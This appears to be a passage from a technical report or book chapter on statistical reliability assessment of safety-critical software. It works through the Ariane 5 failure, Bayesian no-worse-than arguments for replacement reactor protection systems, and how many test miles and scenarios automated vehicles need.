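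The program calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large. The conversion caused an error that the program had no code to handle, and the unit shut down, as its specification required.

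Because the backup unit ran the same software, it had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart under aerodynamic forces.

The calculation was useless by then because it belonged to a routine that aligns the system before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine continued into the first part of the flight so that a countdown could resume quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the developers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Michael's company could give the same reason for keeping its sensor software, but the reason is good only if the software will run under the same conditions as before.

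The developers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used Ariane 5 trajectory data to check this, and the project partners had agreed to leave those data out of the system's requirements.

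Testing did not make up for the omission, because nobody tested the inertial reference system with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. When engineers later simulated the whole flight control system, they replaced the real inertial reference units with simulated outputs, partly because they considered the units already qualified.

In his 2016 talk, Ladkin used the accident to show why inputs that are merely close to the old ones are not good enough. Daniels and Tudor likewise cite it as a warning that even a small change in operational profile can be catastrophic. The code had stayed the same, but its inputs no longer represented the conditions under which it had worked before.

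This failure had practically no chance of occurring on Ariane 4 trajectories but was practically certain on the one planned for Ariane 5. A thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would have supported a failure probability below 0.003 per flight for Ariane 4, but would have provided no information about Ariane 5. The board concluded that a single ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

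## A protection system replaced by a version thought to be better

The Ariane 5 developers kept the software and changed the rocket. Engineers at nuclear plants commonly do the opposite, keeping the plant and replacing its protection system with a new one that does the same job. The old system may have a long record without failures, while the new one has no record. If there are good reasons to think the new system is at least as reliable, ignoring the old record seems wasteful.

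Some regulators accept comparisons of this kind. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give two examples. In the United States, a manufacturer can get simplified approval for a new medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the previous one.

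An assessor usually cannot be certain that a new system is no worse than the old one, but may believe it with some probability. This belief is called a no-worse-than claim. Littlewood and colleagues observe that practitioners in several industries rely on such claims informally, but apparently no one has worked out what the claims imply for a numerical estimate of reliability.

### A series of small improvements

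Littlewood and Strigini describe how a product's service record might carry forward to its successor. Engineers find the parts that fail most often, redesign them, and test the new parts until they are sure they are better. If the reliability of the whole depends on its parts in a simple way, the new product is almost certainly no less reliable than the old. If each version then stays in service long enough to build a convincing record, a series of these steps could lead from a product of ordinary reliability to one of ultra-high reliability.

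Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this argument works for software. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the load to another that cannot carry it. In any complex system, an intended improvement may introduce a new design fault. They would trust the argument only where the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. For example, engineers can run separate functions on separate hardware, so that an error in one does not spread to the others.

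"No worse" can also be hard to define. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an alarm that warns a human operator. A new model might miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and its effect on safety also depends on its display and the operators' training. The comparison is easy only if the new model behaves almost exactly like the old one.

Doubts also add up over a series of replacements. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the original product meets its target, and is 90% sure at each replacement that the new version is no worse than the last. Each replacement can add ten percentage points of doubt. Without tests of the later versions, the assessor can guarantee only a 49% probability that the fifth replacement meets the target, and by the tenth the guaranteed probability is zero. A regulator who approves each product by comparing it with its predecessor therefore needs either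 much more confidence at each step or new evidence about the latest version.

### Repairs that make software worse

A repair is usually a much smaller change than a replacement, but it can still do harm. The best-known figures come from Adams's study of IBM products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) uses them to compare the number of repairs with their benefit. Faults that caused a failure no more than about once in 1,580 years accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The two most troublesome classes of fault accounted for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures.

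Most of the repairs therefore gained very little, so even a small risk of introducing a new fault could outweigh the benefit. On Adams's figures, the average failure rate per fault is about one failure in 118 years. Suppose that any new fault has this average rate. Repairing a fault with the lowest rate, one failure in 5,000 years, then makes the software less reliable on average if the repair has more than about a 2.4% chance of introducing a new fault. For a fault that causes a failure once in 158 years, the break-even chance is about 75%.

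Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams as evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. Cobb and Mills credit him with a stronger finding, that most of the failures he traced came from earlier attempts to repair something else. This reading suited their argument for a development method that avoids conventional debugging. Adams studied large commercial systems of the 1970s and 1980s, so his findings may not apply to a small protection system whose repairs get much closer scrutiny.

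Littlewood shows a similar levelling-off in a different system, where engineers had corrected software and hardware design faults over several hundred failures. The failure rate had fallen to about one failure per 100 hours and was improving ever more slowly. He could not tell whether the rate would approach zero or settle at a level where repairs introduced new faults as fast as they removed old ones.

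A repair can be unlikely to do harm and still bring no benefit on average. In the calculation above, repairs to the rarest faults bring no average benefit if 2.4% of them introduce a new fault, even though an assessor could be about 98% sure that any particular repair had left the software no worse. A no-worse-than claim leaves open how bad the new system would be if the claim were false, so a cautious method has to allow for the worst case.

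### Adding the doubts together

Statisticians already had a way to use the records of older systems. In a two-stage Bayesian model, an analyst treats the old and new systems as random members of one population, estimates from the old records how failure rates vary within it, and uses the result as a prior for the new system. The nuclear industry has used such models. Littlewood and colleagues see two difficulties. The analyst must specify a probability distribution over possible populations, which is even harder than specifying a prior for one system. The systems must also be similar enough to treat as members of one population, which is hard to show for software.

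Their own method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), and in its simplest version it needs only three numbers. The old system, A, and the new system, B, must meet the same requirements under the same operational profile. The assessor believes that A's pfd is at most pA, with a doubt of α, and that B is no worse than A, with probability c:

P(pfd of A ≤ pA) = 1 - α

P(pfd of B ≤ pfd of A) = c

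If B is no worse than A and A meets its target, B's pfd is also at most pA. The assessor has not said how likely both beliefs are to be true together, but the probability is at least c - α. B is no worse than A with probability c, and the probability that this is true while A misses its target is at most α, because A misses its target with probability α.

In every other case, B might fail on every demand. The highest possible mean for B's pfd is therefore

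(c - α) × pA + (1 - (c - α)) × 1 = 1 - (c - α)(1 - pA)

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that A's pfd is at most 10^-3 and 90% sure that B is no worse. Then pA is 0.001, α is 0.01 and c is 0.9. B's pfd is therefore at most 10^-3 with probability at least 0.89, and the bound is 1 - 0.89 × 0.999, or about 0.111.

Almost all of this comes from the 11% doubt, ten percentage points of which concern the replacement, so more evidence that A meets its target would barely lower the bound. Even if the assessor were certain that A's pfd was at most 10^-3, the bound would fall only to 0.101. If c is no greater than α, the bound is 1, because all the cases where B is no worse than A might then be cases where A misses its target.

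### What testing the new system adds

Suppose B handles n demands without a failure. The calculation is then the same as for a single reactor protection system. The worst prior for B puts 89% of the belief at exactly pA and the remaining 11% at a higher value z.

For 1,000 demands, z is about 0.00204. Passing the test raises the belief at pA to 95.8% and leaves 4.2% at z, so the mean is 0.958 × 0.001 plus 0.042 × 0.00204, or about 0.00104.

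The table gives the bound for three values of c, with the same pA and α.

| Failure-free demands on B | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

With c = 0.9, a test of just ten demands reduces the bound by a factor of more than 20, and a test of a thousand brings it within 5% of pA. After a thousand demands, the exact value of c hardly matters. Even an assessor who gives B only an even chance of being no worse than A would get a bound of about 0.0013.

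But the bound never falls below pA, which is 0.001 here. The assessor's beliefs allow A to have a pfd of exactly 0.001 and B to be exactly as good, so the worst prior gives no probability to lower values, as in the reactor example. After a million failure-free demands on B, the bound would still be 0.001, although the zero-failure bound for B alone would be 4.6 × 10^-6 at 99% confidence. Littlewood and colleagues call this "clearly an unhelpfully bullish way to be cautious".

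Better evidence about A lowers the floor. Suppose the assessor has seen about 46,000 failure-free demands on A and is 99% sure that its pfd is at most 10^-4. With c = 0.9, a thousand failure-free demands on B then give a bound of about 1.4 × 10^-4. Without A's record, the same test of B and a uniform prior would give a posterior mean of about 10^-3.

Real demands on a protection system are rare, so most of the evidence about A would have to come from simulated demands, as at Sizewell B.

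The calculation also assumes that the demands in the test are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor of a single system can drop this assumption by including any doubts about it in the assessment.

### If the old system may have no faults

The floor disappears if the assessor's probability θ that A is fault-free is high enough. If A is fault-free and B is no worse, B must be fault-free too, so the probability that both are fault-free is at least θ + c - 1, where c is the probability that B is no worse than A. With θ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, it is at least 0.4, because under the worst prior the whole 10% chance that B is worse falls on cases where A is fault-free.

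Littlewood and colleagues calculate the effect with the same pA of 0.001 and α of 0.01. The column with θ = 0 repeats the earlier result for comparison.

| Failure-free demands on B | θ = 0, c = 0.9 | θ = 0.5, c = 0.9 | θ = 0.95, c = 0.9 | θ = 0.95, c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 × 10^-3 | 4.7 × 10^-3 | 4.2 × 10^-3 | 7.5 × 10^-4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 3.6 × 10^-4 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 2.3 × 10^-5 |
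| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 6.1 × 10^-6 | 2.3 × 10^-6 |

With θ = 0.5, c = 0.9 and 1,000 demands, the worst prior for B puts 40% of the belief at a failure probability of zero, 49% at 0.001 and 11% at about 0.0014. A fault-free system always passes the test, while a system with either of the other failure probabilities often fails it, so passing raises the probability that B is fault-free from 40% to about 66%. With longer tests, the bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demands.

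This works only if θ is greater than 1 - c. If the assessor is 90% sure that B is no worse than A but only 10% sure that A is fault-free, B could be worse in exactly the cases where A has no faults, so the floor remains.

The argument also fails when engineers replace A because it failed and they have corrected the fault, which is one of the most common situations. A was then certainly not fault-free, so θ is zero. The argument is more suitable when A has never failed and is being replaced for another reason, such as obsolete hardware. Even then the assessor has to justify θ, and Littlewood and colleagues consider it an open question how best to do so.

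### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

An assessor may know enough about A to give a complete probability distribution for its pfd, and may also be certain that B is no worse. Using A's distribution as the prior for B is then cautious before B has been tested, because no distribution that B's pfd could have under these beliefs has a higher mean. Littlewood and colleagues show that using this prior becomes optimistic after B completes a test without failure.

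Suppose, for example, that A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-1. If B's pfd has the same distribution and B handles 1,000 demands without failing, the assessor can rule out 10^-1, because a system that bad would almost certainly have failed. B's mean pfd then falls to about 10^-5.

Now suppose that B has a pfd of 10^-3 where A would have one of 10^-1, and that the two are otherwise equal. B is then never worse than A and has an even chance of being a hundred times better. But a system with a pfd of 10^-3 has a 37% chance of passing the test, so after B passes there is still a 27% probability that its pfd is 10^-3, and its mean pfd is about 2.8 × 10^-4. This is 28 times the figure from A's distribution, because a mediocre system is much harder to detect by testing than a very bad one.

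The worst prior for B comes from the same effect. It matches A's distribution up to some value z, and all the probability that A's distribution has above z is placed at z. Littlewood and colleagues work this out for a beta distribution, a standard form for an unknown probability, with parameters 0.9 and 900 and a mean of about 10^-3. The second column below shows the mean after n failure-free demands, 0.9/(900.9 + n), if an assessor uses this distribution directly as B's prior. The other columns show the worst cases from Littlewood and colleagues.

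| Failure-free demands on B | A's distribution as B's prior | Worst case, c = 1 | Worst case, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10^-4 | 5.0 × 10^-4 | 6.5 × 10^-4 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10^-5 | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 |
| 100,000 | 8.9 × 10^-6 | 2.6 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |

After 1,000 demands the direct method is only slightly optimistic, but after 100,000 its answer is about a third of the worst case. If the assessor is only 90% sure that B is no worse than A, the worst case again has a floor, at 8.6 × 10^-5. A has a 10% chance of being better than that, and the worst prior assumes that B is worse than A in exactly those cases.

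Littlewood and colleagues wonder whether a different kind of no-worse-than claim would give better results. One candidate is that B's pfd is at least as likely as A's to be below any given value. This claim alone would not remove the optimism, because any distribution for B that satisfies it is also possible for an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A. The worst case is therefore the same as in the column for c = 1.

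### How much testing the old record saves

Littlewood and colleagues compare these results with classical test lengths. With 90% confidence that B is no worse (c = 0.9), 100,000 failure-free demands bring the worst-case mean pfd down to 1.14 × 10^-4. A classical test would support that pfd at 99% confidence after 40,394 failure-free demands. With certainty that B is no worse (c = 1), the same 100,000 demands give 2.63 × 10^-5, and a classical test would need about 175,000 to support that figure. On this comparison, certainty reduces the testing by over 40%, while 90% confidence more than doubles it.

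The CBI figure is a mean and the classical figure is an upper bound, so the two are not strictly comparable. Under a uniform prior, the posterior mean would reach 1.14 × 10^-4 after about 8,800 demands and 2.63 × 10^-5 after about 38,000. Comparing means, the cautious assessor needs more tests than one with a uniform prior, even when certain that B is no worse. The uniform prior needs fewer tests only because it gives most of its probability to systems that a short test would rule out.

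The old record is most useful when the new system has had little testing. Given only pA = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, ten failure-free demands on B give a CBI bound of about 0.005, compared with a mean of 0.083 under a uniform prior. After about a thousand demands the two are almost equal, and beyond that the floor at pA makes the CBI bound higher. A no-worse-than claim therefore helps a plant most when it can run only a few hundred tests on a replacement. If it can run the 46,000 or so needed for a pfd of 10^-4, it may do better to rely on the new system's own record, unless the evidence about the old one is exceptionally strong.

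When the worst-case result is too pessimistic to use in a safety case, Littlewood and colleagues suggest using it to check more optimistic methods. An assessor can work out what values of c and θ would make the worst-case result match the optimistic one. If the match requires near-certainty that B is no worse than A, or a high probability that A was fault-free, and nobody can defend that belief, the optimistic figure deserves less trust.

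### Where confidence in the replacement could come from

All of this depends on c. Littlewood and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily, and knew of no case in which practitioners had put a number on their confidence in a no-worse-than claim. They think doing so may be feasible in some cases, and suggest several kinds of evidence to use.

When B is a repaired version of A, they argue that 0.5 is a conservative value for c because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. That may be true of most repairs, but if, as Littlewood and Strigini say, a repair to some old systems is as likely to do harm as good, 0.5 leaves no margin for those systems. The evidence about A is also weaker after a failure. With one failure, supporting a pfd of 10^-3 at 99% confidence takes about 6,600 demands, compared with 4,603 if there were none.

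Littlewood suggests that an organisation could also estimate the chance that its latest repair did harm from the proportion of its past repairs that did, although he expects this proportion to be hard to measure. The difficulty is that a bad repair may introduce a fault that, like some in Adams's data, causes a failure only once in thousands of years, and the organisation would then count the repair as a success. The estimate of c would be too high, though the faults most likely to be missed are also the ones that do least harm.

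B can be less reliable than A even if the only difference is that B has a component that is more reliable by its own specification. This can happen if the specification misdescribes what the system needs from the component. In this case c is the assessor's confidence that the design contains no such mistake.

The case is stronger when B is A with extra checks or a monitor added, so that B tolerates some situations in which A would have failed. Only the additions can introduce new kinds of failure. They sometimes do, as when the monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 blanked the pilots' displays. For this reason, c is high but less than 1.

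Automated analysis of the code is another possible source of evidence. Some tools can check a very large number of paths through a program against a formal specification and estimate bounds on its reliability. If the analysis covered every path without error and showed that B had the lower pfd, c would be 1. In practice the tools and the specification may contain mistakes, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing c on statistics of how effective the tools have been.

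How precisely an assessor needs to know c depends on the rest of the argument. With the three-number method, a rough judgement of c is enough once B has passed 1,000 demands. If the argument relies on A being fault-free, c matters much more. With θ = 0.95, the bound after the same test is more than twice as high for c = 0.9 as for c = 0.99. With θ = 0.5, the floor would return if c were 0.5.

Littlewood and colleagues believe that the same mathematics applies when the software stays the same but its environment changes. The probability c is then the confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one, a belief that proved wrong for Ariane 5. As with new software, an assessor who uses the old pfd distribution as the prior and updates it with failure-free operation in the new environment may become too confident, even if that environment is certainly no more demanding.

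## Automated vehicles judged by miles driven

Companies test automated vehicles on public roads and count the miles driven. Human drivers provide a standard of comparison, which reactor protection systems lack. To treat the miles as a reliability test, an assessor first has to assume that the software stays the same throughout.

### The 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ask how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound then requires

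ln(0.05)/ln(1 - 1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At 99% confidence the distance rises to 422 million miles. At 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, it falls to 64 million.

These figures are minimums because they assume that nobody dies during the test. A vehicle exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a vehicle twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe, so even a much safer vehicle could fail the test.

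Once deaths occur, the distances needed are far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Vehicles 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the statistics could be expected to show that they were safer at all.

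The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that miles are independent, and that the human rate is known exactly. The human rate also has to come from comparable driving. Kalra and Paddock use the figure for all roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose fatality rate is about 20 times the average. The national rate suits a vehicle that can drive anywhere. A taxi service limited to certain city streets needs the human rate for those streets, and if that is half the national rate, the required distance doubles.

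One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, accepts that it is usually wrong to assume conditions stay the same, but still finds the calculation useful. If a company's miles would not support its claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is too optimistic.

### Crashes, injuries and deaths

Less serious outcomes are much easier to study because they happen more often. The human rates below are Kalra and Paddock's, and the distances follow from their formulas.

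| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, 95% confidence | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

The early record of Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, was too short to show whether the fleet crashed more or less often than human drivers. From 2009 to 2015 it drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes. Two caused injuries and none caused a death. Seven of the 11 were too minor to require an official report, leaving four. Human drivers would have about 2.5 reported crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have four or more about 24% of the time.

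Even this comparison is rough, because people do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock estimate the true human rate at 382 crashes per 100 million miles, which would double the expected number to five. They also cite an analysis by Blanco and others, who found that Google's vehicles might have fewer crashes involving only property damage but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. Trained operators nearly always sat behind the wheel in such tests, ready to take over, so the record reflects their skill as well as the software's performance. It covers a fleet of 55 vehicles more than a decade ago and does not show how safe today's robotaxis are.

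A larger fleet can show whether it has fewer crashes than human drivers long before it can show whether it has fewer deaths. At human rates, a fleet that drove 100 million miles would have about 190 reported crashes and 77 injuries, so a reduction by half would be obvious. But it would have only about one death, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 34% chance of having none. Fewer injuries make fewer deaths more likely but do not prove it, because software might avoid most ordinary collisions and still handle a few rare situations disastrously.

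Companies also count disengagements, in which control passes from the software to a human driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. Using the rate this way gives companies a reason to lower the count instead of improving the vehicle. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and become slower to take over when they should.

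A fleet's total mileage usually includes miles driven on several software versions. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's road tests, during which Waymo kept updating its software. A vehicle driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour covers about 55,000 miles in three months. A company that changed its software every three months would therefore need about 5,000 vehicles to drive 275 million miles on a single version.

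### What the assessor believes before the test

The classical calculation uses nothing known about a vehicle except its miles. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states a probability q that the fatality rate is at most g, an engineering goal stricter than the required rate p. The method then finds the lowest probability that the rate is below p after n miles without a death.

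The worst prior places the probability q at exactly g, because vehicles at that rate are the least likely of those that meet the goal to produce a clean record. It places the remaining 1 - q just above p, because vehicles there are the most likely of those that miss the requirement to produce one. The two kinds of vehicle complete n miles without a death with probabilities of about e^(-gn) and e^(-pn). By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the rate is below p are therefore at least

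q/(1 - q) × e^((p - g)n)

Suppose that p is 10^-8 per mile, close to the human rate, g is 10^-9, and q is 0.9. The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, which takes ln(19/9)/(9 × 10^-9), or about 83 million miles. The classical calculation requires 300 million miles for the same p.

| Prior probability q that the rate is at most 10^-9 | Miles without a death for 95% |
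|---|---|
| 0.1 | 571 million |
| 0.5 | 327 million |
| 0.56 | 300 million |
| 0.9 | 83 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

In their own example, Zhao and colleagues use the 2013 human rate and a goal a hundred times stricter. They find that 69 million miles are enough if q = 0.9, but 476 million are needed if q = 0.1. The classical method requires 275 million.

An assessor with q = 0.9 needs 217 million fewer miles than the classical calculation requires because the prior already gives a 90% probability that the vehicle is ten times better than required. Showing that rate of 10^-9 at 90% confidence by driving alone would take 2.3 billion miles. The 83 million miles only raise the probability that the vehicle meets the requirement from 90% to 95%.

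Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from safety subsystems, such as a monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Unlike the main driving software, these can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. This verification gives good reason for confidence about dangers the monitor can detect, but the monitor can't protect a pedestrian whom its sensors also miss. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, limit the benefit of prior knowledge to designs that justify strong expectations of safety before road testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, still called the choice of suitable priors for these vehicles an open problem.

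As with reactor protection systems, no amount of testing supports a claim stricter than g. Claims only slightly weaker than g require many miles. With q = 0.9, CBI requires more miles than the classical method whenever p is less than about 1.3 times g.

With p = 10^-8, g = 10^-9 and q = 0.9, one death during the test raises the required distance from 83 million miles to about 1.7 billion, compared with 474 million for the classical method after one death. To allow for a death, Zhao and colleagues add a lower limit on the fatality rate, 10^-15 per mile in their example, because even perfect software could not prevent every hardware failure. Under the worst prior, the good vehicles then sit at this limit, where a death is least likely. The company might redesign the vehicle after a fatal crash, which could make the earlier miles obsolete.

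### When one mile resembles the next

These calculations treat each mile as an independent trial, but a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with a model that J. Klotz published in 1973. In the model, x is the chance of a failure on any given mile, and λ is the chance that a failure on one mile is followed by another on the next. If λ equals x, the miles are independent. If λ is greater than x, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes.

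In this model, the chance that a failure follows a successful mile is (1 - λ)x/(1 - x). When λ = 1, this is zero, so a vehicle that completes the first mile safely also completes all the others. The chance of no failures is therefore 1 - x, however long the test. In an earlier paper on reactor protection, Salako and Zhao point out that in this case a system with a failure probability of just over 10^-4 could be almost certain to pass any number of tests.

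An assessor who cannot rule out such correlation assigns it a probability d. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, the required rate is 10^-8 and the goal is 10^-10. They find that further miles without a death eventually reduce the worst-case confidence that the vehicle meets the requirement. The table uses their worst-case prior with q = 0.9.

| Miles without a death | Independent miles | d = 1% | d = 5% |
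|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 96.0% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 50 billion | over 99.9% | 38% | 11% |

Confidence falls because even a vehicle that meets the goal exactly would probably cause a death in 50 billion miles, whereas a perfectly correlated one would probably cause none. No test fleet is likely to drive that far on one version. The doubt also caps the assessor's confidence at q/(q + d), which matters more in practice. With d = 5%, the cap is 94.7%, so the assessor can never reach 95% confidence.

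Doubt about whether tests are independent can matter much sooner when the required reliability is lower. Salako and Zhao consider a system that has passed 100,000 tests, with a target failure probability of 10^-5 per test. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10^-5. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, that bound rises to 0.1.

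Taken literally, Salako and Zhao's model implies that a vehicle whose miles have perfectly correlated outcomes will never fail once it has completed the first mile without failure, so it is odd to call it dangerous. The model makes more sense if the correlation represents a hidden problem with the test, such as two that Salako and Zhao mention: unusually easy conditions and checking procedures that miss failures. Such problems may not carry over into service, and more miles of the same kind won't reveal them. An assessor would learn more from testing on different routes and auditing the records.

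A few failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty, although it takes many more miles. But if the failures are few and isolated and d is at least as large as q, the worst-case confidence is zero, however far the vehicle drives.

### Records that omit the type of failure

The operating record may also lack important details. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that checks each driving plan and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a false negative). If these failures have probabilities P and Q per decision, the monitor fails with probability P + Q.

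With full records, the probability of a particular sequence containing j false positives and k false negatives in n decisions is

P^j × Q^k × (1 - P - Q)^(n - j - k)

If the record gives only the total number of failures, j + k, the assessor must replace the first two factors with (P + Q)^(j + k). Salako and Muhammad test whether a cautious method remains cautious when the assessor makes this simplification.

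The assessor is 90% sure that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10^-10, and certain that neither P nor Q is below 10^-15. The aim is 95% confidence in some looser bound. As long as the monitor never fails, both kinds of record require the same number of decisions, so the missing detail makes no difference.

Suppose the monitor has made about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions, just enough to reach 95% confidence, and then fails once. At ten decisions a second, that record would take a thousand vehicles almost three years of non-stop driving. To regain that confidence, the assessor needs about 10^10 further correct decisions if the record omits the type of failure, but about 10^13 if it includes the type.

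Surprisingly, knowing the type of failure makes recovery harder. Suppose the failure was a false positive. Under the worst prior, a good monitor's rare failures are almost all false negatives, with a false positive only once in 10^15 decisions. A bad monitor's failures are mostly false positives, which occur about once in 10^10 decisions. A false positive is therefore about 100,000 times as likely from the bad monitor. If the assessor doesn't know the type of failure, one failure hardly distinguishes the two monitors, because their total failure rates are similar.

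If the assessor can put a lower limit only on P + Q, and not on each separately, no amount of further operation restores confidence. A good monitor might then be incapable of false positives, in which case a single false positive would show that the monitor is not good. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who does not know the types calculate the result for every possible combination and use the lowest result.

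The numbers are illustrative. Salako and Muhammad do not connect failures per decision to crashes per mile, and they limit their results to periods between significant software updates. They also assume that decisions are independent, although a monitor that checks the same traffic many times a second will process nearly the same situation each time. The warning about simplified records still holds, because a method that finds the worst case for one set of data gives no guarantee for a more detailed set.

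Recording the type of failure can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and there is no accident, that does not show the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, so even a detailed record may depend on a model of other drivers' behaviour.

### Scenarios instead of miles

Because driving hundreds of millions of miles is slow, companies also use scenario-based testing. They choose difficult situations, such as a car cutting in at close range, and run them in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. In principle this could greatly reduce the driving needed. Suppose that only one kind of situation can cause a death and that it occurs once in 100,000 miles. A rate of 10^-8 deaths per mile then corresponds to one death in a thousand such situations. About 3,000 random tests of that situation without a death would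 support this rate at 95% confidence, which would otherwise take about 300 million miles of driving without a death.

The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how often each occurs. If a kind of situation left out of the tests causes one death every 50 million miles, the vehicle is more dangerous than a human driver, whatever the test results.

Zhao and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that current practice lacks the statistical basis to deal with this. Testers often measure coverage, the proportion of listed situations they have tried. But coverage does not show how likely the vehicle is to fail in service, so it gives no principled point at which to stop testing. To estimate the risk, testers need the failure probability for each kind of scenario, weighted by how often that kind occurs on the road:

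chance of failure in a random scenario = sum of (frequency of each kind × chance of failure in that kind)

Scenario testing is not always better than ordinary driving at finding faults, although few would dispute that testing difficult situations does find them. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing in which a single fault affects one kind of scenario, and engineers fix it completely if a test reveals it. Suppose there are 100 kinds of scenario, and the fault causes a failure in 1% of the scenarios of one kind. A tester who runs 10,000 tests, 100 of each kind, has a 37% chance of missing the fault.

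Scenario testing would miss the fault 37% of the time, however common the affected kind is in real driving. If that kind makes up 0.1% of real driving, 10,000 scenarios of random driving would miss the fault 90% of the time. If it makes up 10%, they would almost certainly find it. Random driving finds the faults that matter most in service. Fixing many obscure faults may barely improve safety, as with the rare ones that Adams found in IBM software.

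Most scenario testing takes place in simulators, which may not match the road well. Zhao and colleagues propose checking this by comparing failure rates in real and simulated tests. In their example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but reach only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 tests and passes the check.

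The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone put the real rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%.

The check is far weaker for deaths. A sample of 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no deaths, so a simulator that could never produce one would match its death count exactly. A tolerance of two percentage points is also far too wide when the required rate is one death in 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their check can approve an inaccurate simulator when failures are rare. They want assessors to combine it with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development, but leave the method to future work.

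## An automated vehicle whose software or surroundings change

Companies often update the software of automated vehicles and send the vehicles to new places. After each change, someone has to decide how much the earlier miles still count as evidence of reliability. Usually they either keep counting all of the miles or start again from zero.

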